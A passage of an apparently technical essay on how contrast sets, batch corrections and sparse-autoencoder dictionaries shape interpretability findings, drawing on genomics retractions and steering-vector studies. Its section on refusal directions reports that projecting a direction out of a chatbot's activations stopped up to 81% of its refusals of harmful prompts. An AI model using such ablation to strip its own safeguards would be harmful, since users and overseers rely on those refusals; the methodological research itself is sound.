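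In a published comparison of a multiple sclerosis drug with its generic version, some batches contained only one of the two drugs. Nygaard and colleagues found 2,011 genes that differed when they adjusted the data with ComBat first, but only 11 when they included batch in the statistical model. When they replaced the data in the worked example from ComBat's documentation with random numbers, the procedure still produced too many small p-values.

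Li and colleagues confirmed the problem in a simulation with 20,000 genes, of which 2,000 really differed. With an unbalanced design, an ordinary test on ComBat's output had a false positive rate of 18.3% at a nominal 5%. They reduced the rate to 4.8% by calculating the correlations that the adjustment creates between samples and allowing for them in the test. The simpler method of including batch in the regression gave 5.1%, but this rose to about 8% when the batches also differed greatly in how noisy they were.

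The same thing could happen with SAE features. A researcher might adjust thousands of feature strengths for source, while preserving the average difference between deceptive and honest answers, and then test each feature as if the adjusted values were independent. Many of the significant results could reflect noise from a few unusual examples. If the researcher also trains a probe on the adjusted data, and the adjustment used the labels of the test examples, the test activations will contain information about those labels and the probe's test accuracy will be too high.

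### Hidden factors and negative controls

ComBat requires a list of batches, but researchers often don't know which nuisance factors matter. Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) estimates them from the data. *Systematic review of genome-wide gene expression studies of bipolar disorder* describes three steps:

1. Remove the signal due to the property from every gene.
2. Find the groups of genes that still vary together in what remains.
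3. Summarise each group as a "surrogate variable", which a regression can then include like a known batch.

Researchers can combine SVA with ComBat to handle both known and unknown factors, according to Bioconductor's software guide. SVA works only if the hidden factor varies at least partly independently of the property. If every deceptive answer comes from one source and every honest answer from another, SVA's first step removes the average difference between the sources along with the effect of deception, so its second step can't detect that difference.

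Negative controls provide outside information. Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2012), in *Using control genes to correct for unwanted variation in microarray data*, introduced a method called RUV, for "remove unwanted variation". It relies on genes that researchers already know are unaffected by the property. Any variation in those genes must come from something else, so RUV estimates the unwanted factors from them alone and then corrects the other genes. In matrix form, the model is

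Y = Xβ + Wα + noise

where Y holds the measurements, X the property, W the unwanted factors, and β and α their effects on each gene. For the control genes, β is zero.

Control genes can reveal how much of an unwanted factor each sample has, but not how strongly that factor affects the other genes. If X and W are identical, the other genes show only the sum of β and α. Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2015), in *Correcting gene expression data*, tested several corrections on simulated data, without telling any method which samples had the property. Their error measure is the squared distance between the corrected data and the data without unwanted variation, relative to the size of the latter:

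| Correction | Property and nuisance nearly independent | Property and nuisance identical |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| ComBat | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| RUV, removing all variation along W | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| The same, with unsuitable control genes | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| RUV, removing part of it | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Replicates | 0.32 | 0.30 |

When the property and the nuisance factor are identical, full removal has almost the same error as no correction, but its error comes from deleting the property along with the nuisance.

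Partial removal solves this problem less well than it appears to, because it is mostly a compromise between keeping and deleting the variation in the shared directions. In this simulation, the two effects are equally large on average, and deleting half of that variation would give an error of about 0.33. Deleting half is the best guess when nothing distinguishes the two effects, but it will be wrong for most individual genes. Jacob and colleagues also gave each method the settings they had used to generate the data, which a researcher with real data wouldn't have.

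The replicates are more useful because they are samples of the same tissue processed twice under different conditions, so the difference between them contains only unwanted variation. Together with the control genes, they let the method estimate α without β, which is why the error is about the same in both columns. But the replicates are additional data, so this improvement doesn't come from analyzing the original samples better.

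Genomics researchers disagree about how carefully they need to choose the controls. *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* reports that a version of RUV based on replicates is robust to the choice, and that even treating every gene as a control can work if the samples are properly randomised. *Assessing and removing the effect of unwanted technical variations in microbiome data* found that results varied with the choice of controls, and were worst when the only controls were microbes that the experimenters had added. *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* accepts any controls that improve the corrected data on various metrics. This is risky because the data may score better on some of those metrics by agreeing with what researchers already expect.

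It is unclear what would serve as a negative control inside a language model. Even a seemingly unrelated SAE feature, such as one for bulleted lists, would be a bad control in a study of deception if the model formats its lies differently from its honest answers.

### Signatures from microbes that weren't there

Corrections can also create a difference that the raw data don't contain. In 2020, Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that 32 of 33 types of cancer had a distinctive mix of microbes. They used 17,625 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a collection of tumour and blood data from many sequencing centres. To remove batch effects, they transformed the counts of microbial DNA with Voom-SNM, then trained classifiers on the result. Most classifiers were 95% to 100% accurate.

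In *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) traced some of that accuracy to the transformation. In one version of the data, the most important microbe for recognising a cancer of the adrenal gland was *Hepandensovirus*, which infects shrimp. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained its DNA, and none of the 79 tumours of this type did. Yet after the transformation, 71 of the 79 tumours had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low.

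Gihawi and colleagues then selected samples and microbes for which every raw count was zero, replaced the zeros with the transformed values, and ran the original classifier code. The classifiers should have failed, but their median sensitivity was 0.94 and their median specificity 0.90. For 14 of the 32 cancer types, the new classifiers did at least as well as the originals. This is very strong evidence that the transformation had added information about cancer type, though they couldn't say exactly how.

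The raw counts were also inflated, because millions of human DNA fragments had remained in the samples and many of them matched bacterial genomes that were contaminated with human sequences. In the bladder cancer samples, 98.5% of the counts of ten or more were at least ten times too high.

The original team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues, 2024). They pointed out that the correction used no information about cancer type. When they trained new classifiers within each sequencing centre, those trained on raw and corrected counts performed equally well and relied on similar microbes. A newer correction designed for microbiome data gave similar results, as did a new analysis with stricter removal of human DNA. They argued that the original databases contained little human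 contamination and that the lower counts in the reanalysis came from using a newer human reference genome.

The comparison within centres is reasonable evidence that the correction added little within each centre. It can't show that the original classifiers were sound, because they used samples from all the centres together. A correction can mark the cancer type even if it doesn't use the cancer type as an input. If it shifts each centre's data by a different amount, the values that were zero can identify the centre, and so any cancer that mostly came from that centre. Classifiers trained within one centre would not reveal this.

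*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024, with the agreement of all its authors. According to the notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), expert review confirmed that some findings were affected and the corresponding conclusions "are no longer supported". Rob Knight, who led the research, later called the retraction warranted but maintained that the major conclusions are true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*. At least one study that used the data has also been retracted. In *Retraction Note*, Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew their work on predicting cancer survival after they reanalysed their data with an updated method and couldn't reproduce the results.

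Interpretability researchers could easily copy the test with empty data by replacing the activations with random numbers, keeping the real labels and sources, and running the whole analysis. Any accuracy above chance would have to come from the analysis itself.

### Projecting a direction out of activations

Interpretability researchers usually correct a vector instead of the data. If *u* is a direction of length 1 that represents a nuisance factor, they remove its component from the difference in means *v*:

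*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u*)*u*

In the earlier example, the contrast between deceptive and honest answers gave *d* + 2.4*r*, where *d* stood for deception and *r* for role-play. Projecting out *r* leaves exactly *d*, because the two are at right angles. If their cosine were 0.5, the projection would also remove the part of deception that lies along *r*. The result would still have a cosine of 0.87 with *d*, up from 0.73 before the projection.

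The difficulty is finding *r*. If every deceptive answer were role-play and no honest answer were, the dataset would yield only a vector that mixes deception and role-play, and projecting it out would leave nothing. The researcher needs examples in which role-play varies and deception doesn't, such as honest answers given in and out of character.

When researchers don't know which nuisance factors to remove, they can use neutral text to look for them. A prominent example is Anthropic's 2026 work on emotion vectors, by Sofroniew and colleagues. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) describes the method. For each of 171 emotions, it averages a model's activations over stories that express the emotion and subtracts the average over all the emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that things unrelated to emotion could affect how strongly activations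 lined up with these vectors. They therefore ran the model on emotionally neutral transcripts, took enough principal components to explain 50% of the variance, and removed those components from every emotion vector. With the components as the columns of a matrix U, the corrected vector is

*v*′ = (I − UUᵀ)*v*

The neutral text is a second background set, and its contents determine what the projection removes. Sofroniew and colleagues didn't publish theirs, so the replication needed a new set. Among other studies, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) uses 40 neutral stories and the same 50% rule, while *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) removes the first ten components of 96 neutral passages, regardless of how much variance they explain.

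This correction assumes that the nuisance factors vary a lot in neutral text and that the property doesn't overlap with them. Either assumption can fail. If most grief stories take place at funerals and none of the neutral stories mention death, the grief vector will still include a component for funerals. If the neutral stories range from formal to chatty, the projection might remove part of a vector for reverence, which people often express formally.

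There is less evidence than one might expect that such corrections help. *Reading Between The Lines* (2026) built vectors for 23 emotions, cleaned them with 250 neutral stories, and tested them on new stories. The correct emotion ranked 3.9 on average, compared with 12 by chance. This shows that the cleaned vectors work, but the uncleaned vectors might have done just as well.

*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a steering vector by comparing moments when a model changes course in a mathematical problem with moments when it carries out routine steps. Changes of course are more common at difficult points, so the vector also picks up the subject and difficulty of the question. The paper corrects for this by running the model on the questions alone and projecting the directions that represent them out of the vector. It calls this a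 heuristic and notes that it will weaken the vector if the behaviour overlaps with those directions.

Removing what several vectors share can also make them look more distinct than they are. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) studies four emotion vectors in a speech model, three of which were closely aligned with a common direction. Removing that direction changed the cosine between "angry" and "happy" from 0.69 to −0.56 but didn't completely fix steering. Most of the change in the cosine may be arithmetic. If three vectors are equally similar to one another, removing their common part leaves remainders with a cosine of −0.5, whatever the vectors represent.

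Even vectors at right angles can affect the same behaviour. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) investigates cases where steering a model towards one behaviour also produces another. Projecting the second behaviour's direction out of the steering vector at each layer did not always prevent this, so overlap between the two vectors was not the whole explanation. Later layers may connect the behaviours, or a single direction may not capture everything that leads to the second one.

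### Contrastive Covariance Steering

Xenos and colleagues propose a correction that needs neither nuisance labels nor neutral text. Contrastive Covariance Steering uses a dataset with many concepts and treats all the concepts other than the target as examples of nuisance variation. It has four steps:

1. Average the means of all the classes to get a grand mean, and subtract it from the target's mean. Call the result δ₍t₎.
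2. For each class *c*, compute the scatter S₍c₎ = Σ₍c₎ + δ₍c₎δ₍c₎ᵀ, where Σ₍c₎ is the covariance within the class and δ₍c₎ is the distance of its mean from the grand mean.
3. Form A = S₍t₎ − *r* × (average scatter of the other classes), and put its *k* leading eigenvectors into a matrix W.
4. Project the target's displacement onto them to get the steering vector, *v* = WWᵀδ₍t₎.

Step 3 resembles contrastive PCA, with *r* in place of α. Unlike in contrastive PCA, the scatter in step 3 includes the shift between class means, so the method can keep a property that every target example has.

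A small example shows what *r* does. Suppose the target class is displaced by 1 along a concept axis and by 2 along a topic axis, because its examples come mostly from one topic. The variance within the target class is 1 along each axis, and the other classes have a scatter of 1 along the concept axis and 4 along the topic axis, with no correlation between the two. With one eigenvector, the results are:

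| *r* | Cosine of the steering vector with the concept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.00 |

The correction works here because the other classes vary more along the topic axis than along the concept axis. If their scatter were 4 along both axes, the penalty would be the same in both directions and the cosine would stay at 0.45 for every value of *r*.

In Xenos and colleagues' test, a planted topic confound cut the mean-based vector's score from 0.565 to 0.306, but the projected vector scored 0.543. Its cosine with the topic direction was only 0.071. Projection gave about 86% of the improvement that came from deleting the topic direction, without needing topic labels. It also improved the mean-based vector's score on the ordinary AxBench data by 0.17 to 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 2, although asking for the concept in the prompt still worked better.

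These are good results, but the planted confound suited the method. Examples of the other concepts naturally differ in topic, so topic shows up in their scatter. If the examples of the target concept were all questions and those of the other nine concepts were all statements, being a question would separate the target from the other classes exactly as the concept does. No value of *r* could then remove the confound and keep the concept.

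Choosing the nuisance classes is therefore another way of choosing the background, and classes closely related to the target would penalise part of the concept itself. When Xenos and colleagues drew the extra nuisance concepts at random, five to ten gave most of the benefit. The score peaked at 20 and declined at 50, perhaps because a larger pool is more likely to contain concepts related to the target. They also chose *r* and *k* for each concept by how well the resulting vector steered, and the vector that steers best may not be the one that represents the concept most purely.

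### When to collect more data

Correction is worth trying when the property and the nuisance factor overlap only partly, the researcher knows the factor or can estimate it separately, and enough samples have one without the other to give a reliable estimate. The formulas from Nygaard and colleagues provide a quick check on this last condition by giving the effective sample size, which is the size of a balanced design that would be equally informative. In the example with 9 cases and 1 control, the 20 samples have an effective size of about 7. If the effective size is close to the actual sample size, the adjustment is unlikely to do much harm. Otherwise, it is safer to include the nuisance factor in the regression than to remove its effect from the data first.

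When the overlap is complete, as it nearly was for species and sequencing batch in the mouse ENCODE data, the researcher needs new examples, but possibly not many. Suppose there are 500 deceptive answers, all from one source, and 500 honest answers, all from another. Adding 50 honest answers from the first source and 50 deceptive ones from the second would make the whole dataset as informative as about 360 balanced examples, if the effects of source and deception add and the new examples are typical of their sources. Splitting the 100 new examples evenly among all four combinations of source and honesty would make the dataset only about half as informative.

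An easier correction is possible if the nuisance factor comes from how the researcher processed the text, for instance with a different prompt template for each group. The researcher can run the same texts through both templates and measure how the activations differ when the content is identical. *Correcting batch effects in large-scale multiomics studies using a reference-material-based ratio method* describes a similar method that biologists sometimes use, in which they measure the same reference sample in every batch and express the other measurements relative to it. Biologists have to include the reference when they run the batch, but a researcher working with a language model can run the texts through both templates at any time. This correction doesn't work for differences in the content itself, such as the subjects that two groups of users tend to ask about.

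## Measuring how much the result changes with the contrast set

A researcher can measure how much a result depends on the contrast set by changing the set and rerunning the analysis. One way to change it is resampling, which means drawing new examples from the same sources, such as another 100 deceptive answers from the same transcripts. Another is replacement, which means swapping the target set or the background set for an equally defensible alternative.

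Resampling measures only sampling noise. In the earlier example, role-play was much more common among the deceptive answers than the honest ones, so every new sample gives a vector dominated by role-play, and resampling can't reveal the problem. Replacing the honest answers with a set that has just as much role-play does reveal it, because the new vector captures only deception.

An absurd background would change almost any result, so the replacement must be as defensible as the original. Two backgrounds can reasonably be called equally defensible if the researcher could have used either without describing the finding differently. The four backgrounds that Stokes and colleagues used for one list of muscle genes meet this standard.

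### How many examples a direction needs

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* measures sampling noise on 36 datasets of questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. For most datasets, the cosine similarity with a reference steering vector from 500 pairs of examples was above 0.9 for a vector from 100 pairs and above 0.95 for one from 150 pairs.

These figures are somewhat flattering, because the smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs as the reference. Suppose each pair's difference is a common vector plus independent noise, and the noise has *s* times the squared length of the common vector. In a space with many dimensions, the expected cosines are roughly

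*n* pairs against all *N* pairs that include them: √((1 + *s*/*N*) / (1 + *s*/*n*))

two separate samples of *n* pairs: 1 / (1 + *s*/*n*)

If the vector computed from 150 pairs has a cosine of 0.95 with the vector from the full 500, *s* is about 24. Vectors from two separate samples of 150 pairs would then have a cosine of only 0.86.

Comparing two halves of the data avoids the overlap. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports cosines of at least 0.91 between halves for nearly all its vectors. The exceptions were the image vectors for emotions and spatial relations in two of the models, with cosines of 0.45 to 0.84. Researchers would need more data to tell whether a new background had changed those vectors.

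A vector that is very stable under resampling can still change a lot under replacement. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* builds vectors for each behaviour with seven types of prompt, which differ in whether they include an instruction, five worked examples or a fixed answer. When the prompts had an instruction and no fixed answer, ten pairs were enough to produce a vector with a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector on most datasets. But vectors from the three prompt types without a fixed answer had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with one another. Across all seven types, the cosines ranged from 0.07 to 0.86.

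### Which refusals, compared with what

Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction largely controls whether a chatbot refuses a request. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested how much such a direction depends on the prompts used to find it. They sorted prompts by whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it, then recorded activations just before the model's response. Their reference direction for Gemma-2-9B-IT was the difference between the mean activations for 11,872 harmful prompts that the model refused and 8,048 benign prompts that it answered.

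They then compared directions from other sets of prompts with this one:

| Target set | Background set | What changed | Mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refused | Benign, answered | New samples of 32 prompts each | 0.96 |
| Harmful, refused | Benign, answered | Prompts from a separate benchmark, XSTest | 0.70 |
| Harmful, refused | Harmful, answered | The background | 0.47 |
| Benign, refused | Benign, answered | The target | 0.10 |

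Across 100 resamples, the cosine never fell below 0.90. The other rows show that the direction is specific to the contrast between harmful requests that the model refuses and benign requests that it answers. A researcher who had only run the resampling test would have missed this and concluded that 32 prompts of each kind were enough to find the model's refusal direction.

Sampling noise makes two vectors look less alike than they are, but it can't explain a cosine as low as 0.10. A rough correction divides the observed cosine by √(r₁r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the cosines between repeated samples of each vector. r₁ was 0.92 for the harmful refusals and r₂ was 0.77 for the benign ones, so the corrected cosine is 0.12. Joad and colleagues also got 0.12 when they averaged the repeated samples of each vector before comparing them.

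The contrasts in the last two rows both hold the harmfulness of the request constant. One compares refused and answered harmful prompts, and the other compares refused and answered benign prompts. If activations were sums of separate contributions, harmfulness would cancel in both contrasts, and both would give the same refusal vector. The measured cosine between the two vectors was 0.28, or about 0.3 after correcting for noise.

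One explanation is that the model represents refusal differently for different requests. Another is that the groups differ in more than refusal, which seems likely because the model's responses determined which prompts went into each group. The benign requests it refuses probably look harmful, and the harmful requests it answers are probably mild or disguised. We can't tell from the cosines alone which explanation is right.

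### A shared background raises the cosine

Joad and colleagues also computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others covered incomplete questions, requests beyond the model's abilities and questions that treated the model as a person. Cosines between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6 and ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. For most kinds, directions computed from different samples of prompts had cosines above 0.95 with each other. Overlap between samples inflates that figure for the smaller kinds, since any two samples of 32 from about 50 hate-speech prompts share at least 14, but the gap between same-kind and different-kind cosines is far too large to be noise.

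A cosine of 0.5 should be judged against the cosine that unrelated directions would have. Ten of the 11 directions were computed with the same pool of benign prompts, which can make even unrelated directions look similar. Suppose three groups of text have nothing in common and their average activations are equally far apart. The averages form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from one average to the other two are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5. When two refusal directions share a benign pool, a cosine of 0.5 is therefore no evidence that the two kinds of refusal have anything in common.

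The XSTest direction, the only one computed with its own benign prompts, gives a cleaner comparison. XSTest pairs unsafe requests with safe ones that look similar. The direction's cosine similarities with the other six safety-related directions were 0.39 to 0.72, compared with −0.06 to 0.24 for the four remaining directions. This is fairly good evidence that the safety-related refusals share a component, though that component could represent harmful requests instead of refusal.

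The source of the prompts doesn't seem to be the main factor behind the cosines, though it may also have affected them, because nine of the directions came from contrasting prompts from one benchmark with benign prompts from another. The direction for safety concerns in CoCoNot, a benchmark of requests that models shouldn't simply fulfil, had cosines of 0.81 to 0.89 with the four directions from a different benchmark, SorryBench, but only 0.55 to 0.72 with the other four CoCoNot directions.

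### Measures and what chance would give

Cosine is the usual measure for a pair of directions, but other outputs need other measures:

| Measure | What it compares | Value if unrelated | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Two directions | About 0, give or take 0.016, in 4,096 dimensions | Whether the difference affects the output |
| Principal angles | Two subspaces | Largest cosine about 0.1 for 10 dimensions out of 4,096 | A change in which direction ranks first |
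| Overlap of top features | Two ranked lists | 0.6 shared entries for top-100 lists from 16,384 | Different features with similar meanings |
| Transfer accuracy | A direction from one set, tested on another | AUROC of 0.5 | A confound that both sets contain |
| Behavioural effect | Outputs after steering with each direction | The effect of a random vector of equal length | Differences that cancel in the average |

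A cosine can be judged against the cosine between two random directions, which averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√*D* in *D* dimensions. When *D* is 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, so even a cosine of 0.1 is more than six standard deviations above the random average.

Principal angles suit methods such as contrastive PCA that return several directions at once. If a new background swaps the first and second directions, they still span the same plane, so both principal angles are zero. Comparing the directions in order would give two cosines of 0, which looks like a complete change.

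The number of features that two ranked lists should share by chance is the product of their lengths divided by the size of the dictionary, so two top-100 lists from 16,384 features should share 100 × 100/16,384 ≈ 0.6. The Jaccard index divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features across both lists. If the lists share 40 features, about 65 times as many as expected by chance, the index is only 40/(100 + 100 − 40) = 0.25.

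Transfer accuracy is the best measure when the direction will be used as a detector. A researcher with four contrast sets can train a probe on each, test each probe on all four sets and arrange the scores in a grid. The fair comparison is between probes tested on the same set, because some sets are harder than others regardless of the training data.

### Why shuffled labels are a fairer comparison

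Random directions are too weak a baseline, because activations don't vary equally in every dimension. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* reports an extreme case, in which two random text activations from the middle layers of one model had an average cosine of 0.75. Subtracting one average from another removes whatever all activations share, but the uneven spread remains, so even a meaningless difference in means will tend to lie along the axes where activations vary most. If nearly all the variance were spread evenly over 50 dimensions, two unrelated differences would typically have a cosine of about 1/√50, or 0.14, positive or negative. That is about nine times the size expected for random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

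Shuffling the labels gives a baseline for the cosine between the directions found with two contrast sets. The researcher pools the target and background examples within each set, assigns them at random to two groups of the original sizes, recomputes both directions and records their cosine. Repeating this a thousand times shows what cosines the same model, texts and sample sizes produce when the labels are random. With paired data, the researcher randomly swaps the two members of each pair instead.

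The shuffle should also preserve any overlap between the contrast sets. If two target sets share a background, the researcher can shuffle all three groups together and subtract the same reshuffled background from both reshuffled targets. With equal group sizes, the cosines will centre on 0.5, for the same reason as in the triangle.

This check is even more important for ranked lists of SAE features. For each kind of refusal, Joad and colleagues ranked 16,384 features by the difference in firing rate between refused harmful prompts and answered benign ones, and kept the top 1,000. Two random lists of this length would share about 61 features on average. At each of the three layers tested, any two of the real lists shared at least 731. Joad and colleagues interpret the overlap as evidence that the different kinds of refusal reuse a core set of features.

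The lists may overlap because of how the software broke ties. They measured firing rates at a single token position, where an SAE of this kind often has only around a hundred active features. Across a modest number of similar prompts, fewer than 1,000 features may have fired more often on the refused ones. The rest of each list would then be features tied at zero, and if the software broke ties by index number, it would have added mostly the same features every time. Making lists with shuffled labels would test this. If those lists overlapped just as much, the original overlap would have nothing to do with refusal.

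Shuffling the labels doesn't detect confounds. It breaks the link between the label and everything else, including topic and source, so a direction that represents only topic would easily outperform the shuffled ones. Detecting this confound requires a replacement contrast set with a different topic balance.

### Different directions, similar effects

Joad and colleagues found that steering along any of their 11 directions had a similar effect on how often the model refused, even though the directions differed. By this measure, the choice of contrast set hardly mattered. At a steering strength of 100, Gemma refused at least 88% of benign prompts with every direction.

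Part of the agreement comes from the high strength, because the directions' effects can't differ much when nearly every answer is a refusal. At a strength of 30, Gemma's refusal rate on benign prompts ranged from 38% with several of the directions unrelated to safety to 82% with the direction for unqualified professional advice. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the near-identical effects appear at high strengths, but point out that all the curves have a similar shape.

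Removing the directions gave yet another result. When the researchers projected each direction out of Gemma's activations separately, ten of the 11 removals stopped no more than 4% of the model's refusals of harmful prompts. Removing the direction for help with crimes stopped 14%. In Qwen-7B-Chat, the figures ranged from about 1% to more than 70%. Removing a direction built from a mixture of all 11 kinds stopped 81% of refusals in Gemma, which suggests that the varied target set captured something the narrow ones missed.

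The seven prompt types in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* had similar average effects, and behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were mostly easy to steer with the others. But their effects on individual questions agreed much less, and for some pairs of prompt types these effects were negatively correlated. Two vectors with the same average effect may therefore change the answers to different questions.

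Geometry and behaviour are only loosely related in other experiments as well. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a planted hint towards a wrong answer, and built vectors to make the models mention the hint in their reasoning. In Gemma-3 12B, a vector trained with one type of hint worked about as well on the other types, and the effect depended mainly on the questions used for testing. Vectors trained and tested on the same dataset raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU but only 6 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

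Three of the four hint vectors had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another, so their similar effects are unsurprising. The fourth, from the BBH dataset, also transferred well but did not align with the others. It came from an earlier layer, where the model may use different directions for the same information, so its low cosine is weak evidence of a different mechanism. In Qwen-3.5 9B, by contrast, vectors from different datasets were moderately aligned, but steering had almost no effect on two of the three datasets.

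Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested the relation on a larger scale. They steered three models towards about 50 behaviours each and scored the effects on 67 behaviours. The cosine similarity between two directions explained at most 23% of the variation in how much steering towards one behaviour changed the other. A basic problem is that cosine similarity is symmetric and the effects are not. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with a significant effect both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

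Ong and colleagues also provide a baseline for behavioural effects. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007 on a four-point scale, while the median significant side effect was 0.20 to 0.25. Without this control, a researcher might mistake the general disruption caused by steering for agreement between two directions.

Which measure matters most depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model represents refusal along a particular direction, it is a serious problem when a reasonable replacement for the contrast set gives a direction whose cosine with the original is only 0.10. If the aim is only to make the model refuse more often, that cosine matters much less than how steering with the new direction affects refusals at the strength the researcher plans to use.

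### Changes that come from the dictionary

Results based on SAE features also vary with the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed that sets their starting weights. They matched the features of two dictionaries one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder weights and its decoder weights each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Two smaller dictionaries for Pythia 160M shared 42%, and even with nine seeds, about 35% of the features in a dictionary appeared in no other.

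Many of the unshared features had clear descriptions, so they weren't just noise. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. Older SAE designs that penalise the total strength of the active features were more consistent than those that allow a fixed number of active features.

To measure the effect of the contrast set, a researcher should keep one dictionary fixed while changing the contrast set, then repeat the comparison with dictionaries trained from other seeds. The repeats matter because two teams using the same contrast set could still get different top-ranked features if they train their own dictionaries. With three contrast sets and three seeds, the nine results would show whether the contrast set or the seed changes the top-ranked features more.

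The text used to train the SAE also matters. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds on several datasets. In Pythia 2.8B, the two dictionaries shared 29% of their features when the training text came from the model itself, but only 13% when it came from FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers unlike the text the model had learned from. In all five of the other models they compared, though, the overlap was higher with the Pile, a large public collection of text, than with the model's own text. These figures compare dictionaries trained on the same type of text, so they don't show how many features would remain if the training text changed.

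*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data. It compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens, using Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared feature. For one type of SAE, the share of matching features rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations nearly as well, so a good reconstruction score is little evidence that another run would find the same features.

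The true overlap between independent runs may be even lower. In two of the three example pairs Ghosh and colleagues give, the matching features have the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights, which would make their features easier to match.

The choice of activations mattered even when the amount was the same. Ghosh and colleagues compared random selection with a method that picks activations far from those already chosen. The second method tended to pick large activations, with an average length 19% to 29% above normal. The resulting features usually scored higher on how well a language model could describe them, but the SAEs reconstructed ordinary activations less well.

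Researchers are still working out how much of this variation they can remove. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets a demanding standard, under which separate training runs with unlimited data must produce nearly the same dictionary, apart from the order and sign of its entries. Weaker agreement may be enough for some purposes. Ghosh and colleagues cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the features that vary between seeds lie in small subspaces that recur across seeds. Comparing those subspaces by their principal angles could show agreement that matching individual features would miss.

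### The same feature with a different label

The description of a feature can change with the dataset even when the model, dictionary and feature stay fixed. Joad and colleagues had GPT-4 label SAE features from the 20 prompts that activated each one most, and repeated this on different sets of prompts. On the combined data, GPT-4 labeled feature 550 as commissioning harmful public messages, such as hate speech and defamation. On requests that exceed the model's abilities, it labeled the same feature as unsupported media formats. It labeled feature 7137 as malware and doxxing on the crime prompts, and as translating or transcribing attached media on those requests that exceed the model's abilities.

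Joad and colleagues conclude that the features are sensitive to context. Alternatively, each feature may respond to something the two sets of prompts share, which GPT-4 described too narrowly both times. The 20 strongest examples in a set of crime prompts will all be about crime, whatever the feature represents, so a labeller who sees only those is unlikely to find a broader description.

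## Testing whether a selected feature tracks the property it is named after

A method can select the same feature in every sample, and that feature can still have the wrong name. The contrast set determines which feature the method returns, but the researcher names it, usually after the property the contrast was supposed to isolate. If every example of backtracking in the target set contains the word "wait", a feature for that word will separate the two sets just as well as a feature for backtracking would, and will do so again in the next sample.

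Telling the two apart takes text in which the word and the behaviour occur separately. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, give a pair of examples. Someone who finds a route blocked and turns back to try another is backtracking without saying "wait", while a request to wait by the entrance contains the word but no backtracking. Researchers have four main ways to create such cases, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

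| Test | What the researcher does | Result if only the cue matters | What else could explain that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue injection | Inserts the cue into text without the property | The feature fires | The cue brings some of the property with it |
| Paraphrase | Rewrites text to keep the property and drop the cue | The feature goes quiet | The rewriting lost part of the property |
| Transfer | Uses the feature on a task where cue and property come apart | The errors follow the cue | The model represents the property differently in the new task |
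| Planted distractor | Adds an irrelevant difference to the data and reruns the method | The method returns the distractor | The distractor is stronger than anything in ordinary data |

Cue injection needs only a list of suspected words, and a program can do it. For paraphrases, someone also has to check that the meaning hasn't changed. A transfer test needs a second task with its own labels. Planting a distractor requires repeating the whole analysis, and it tests the method rather than a particular feature. Devbunova's rewriting of chat messages as benchmark questions was a form of cue injection, with a page layout as the cue.

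### Reasoning features that respond to a few words

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied the two least demanding tests on a large scale. Their target sets were worked solutions to hard mathematics problems and step-by-step answers to general questions, and their background set was the Pile. They took 1,000 texts from each source, cut each text to 64 tokens, recorded each SAE feature's highest activation in each text, and kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's *d*. They did this in 22 configurations, of which 14 covered three main models at various layers, six covered three other models, and two used other ranking measures.

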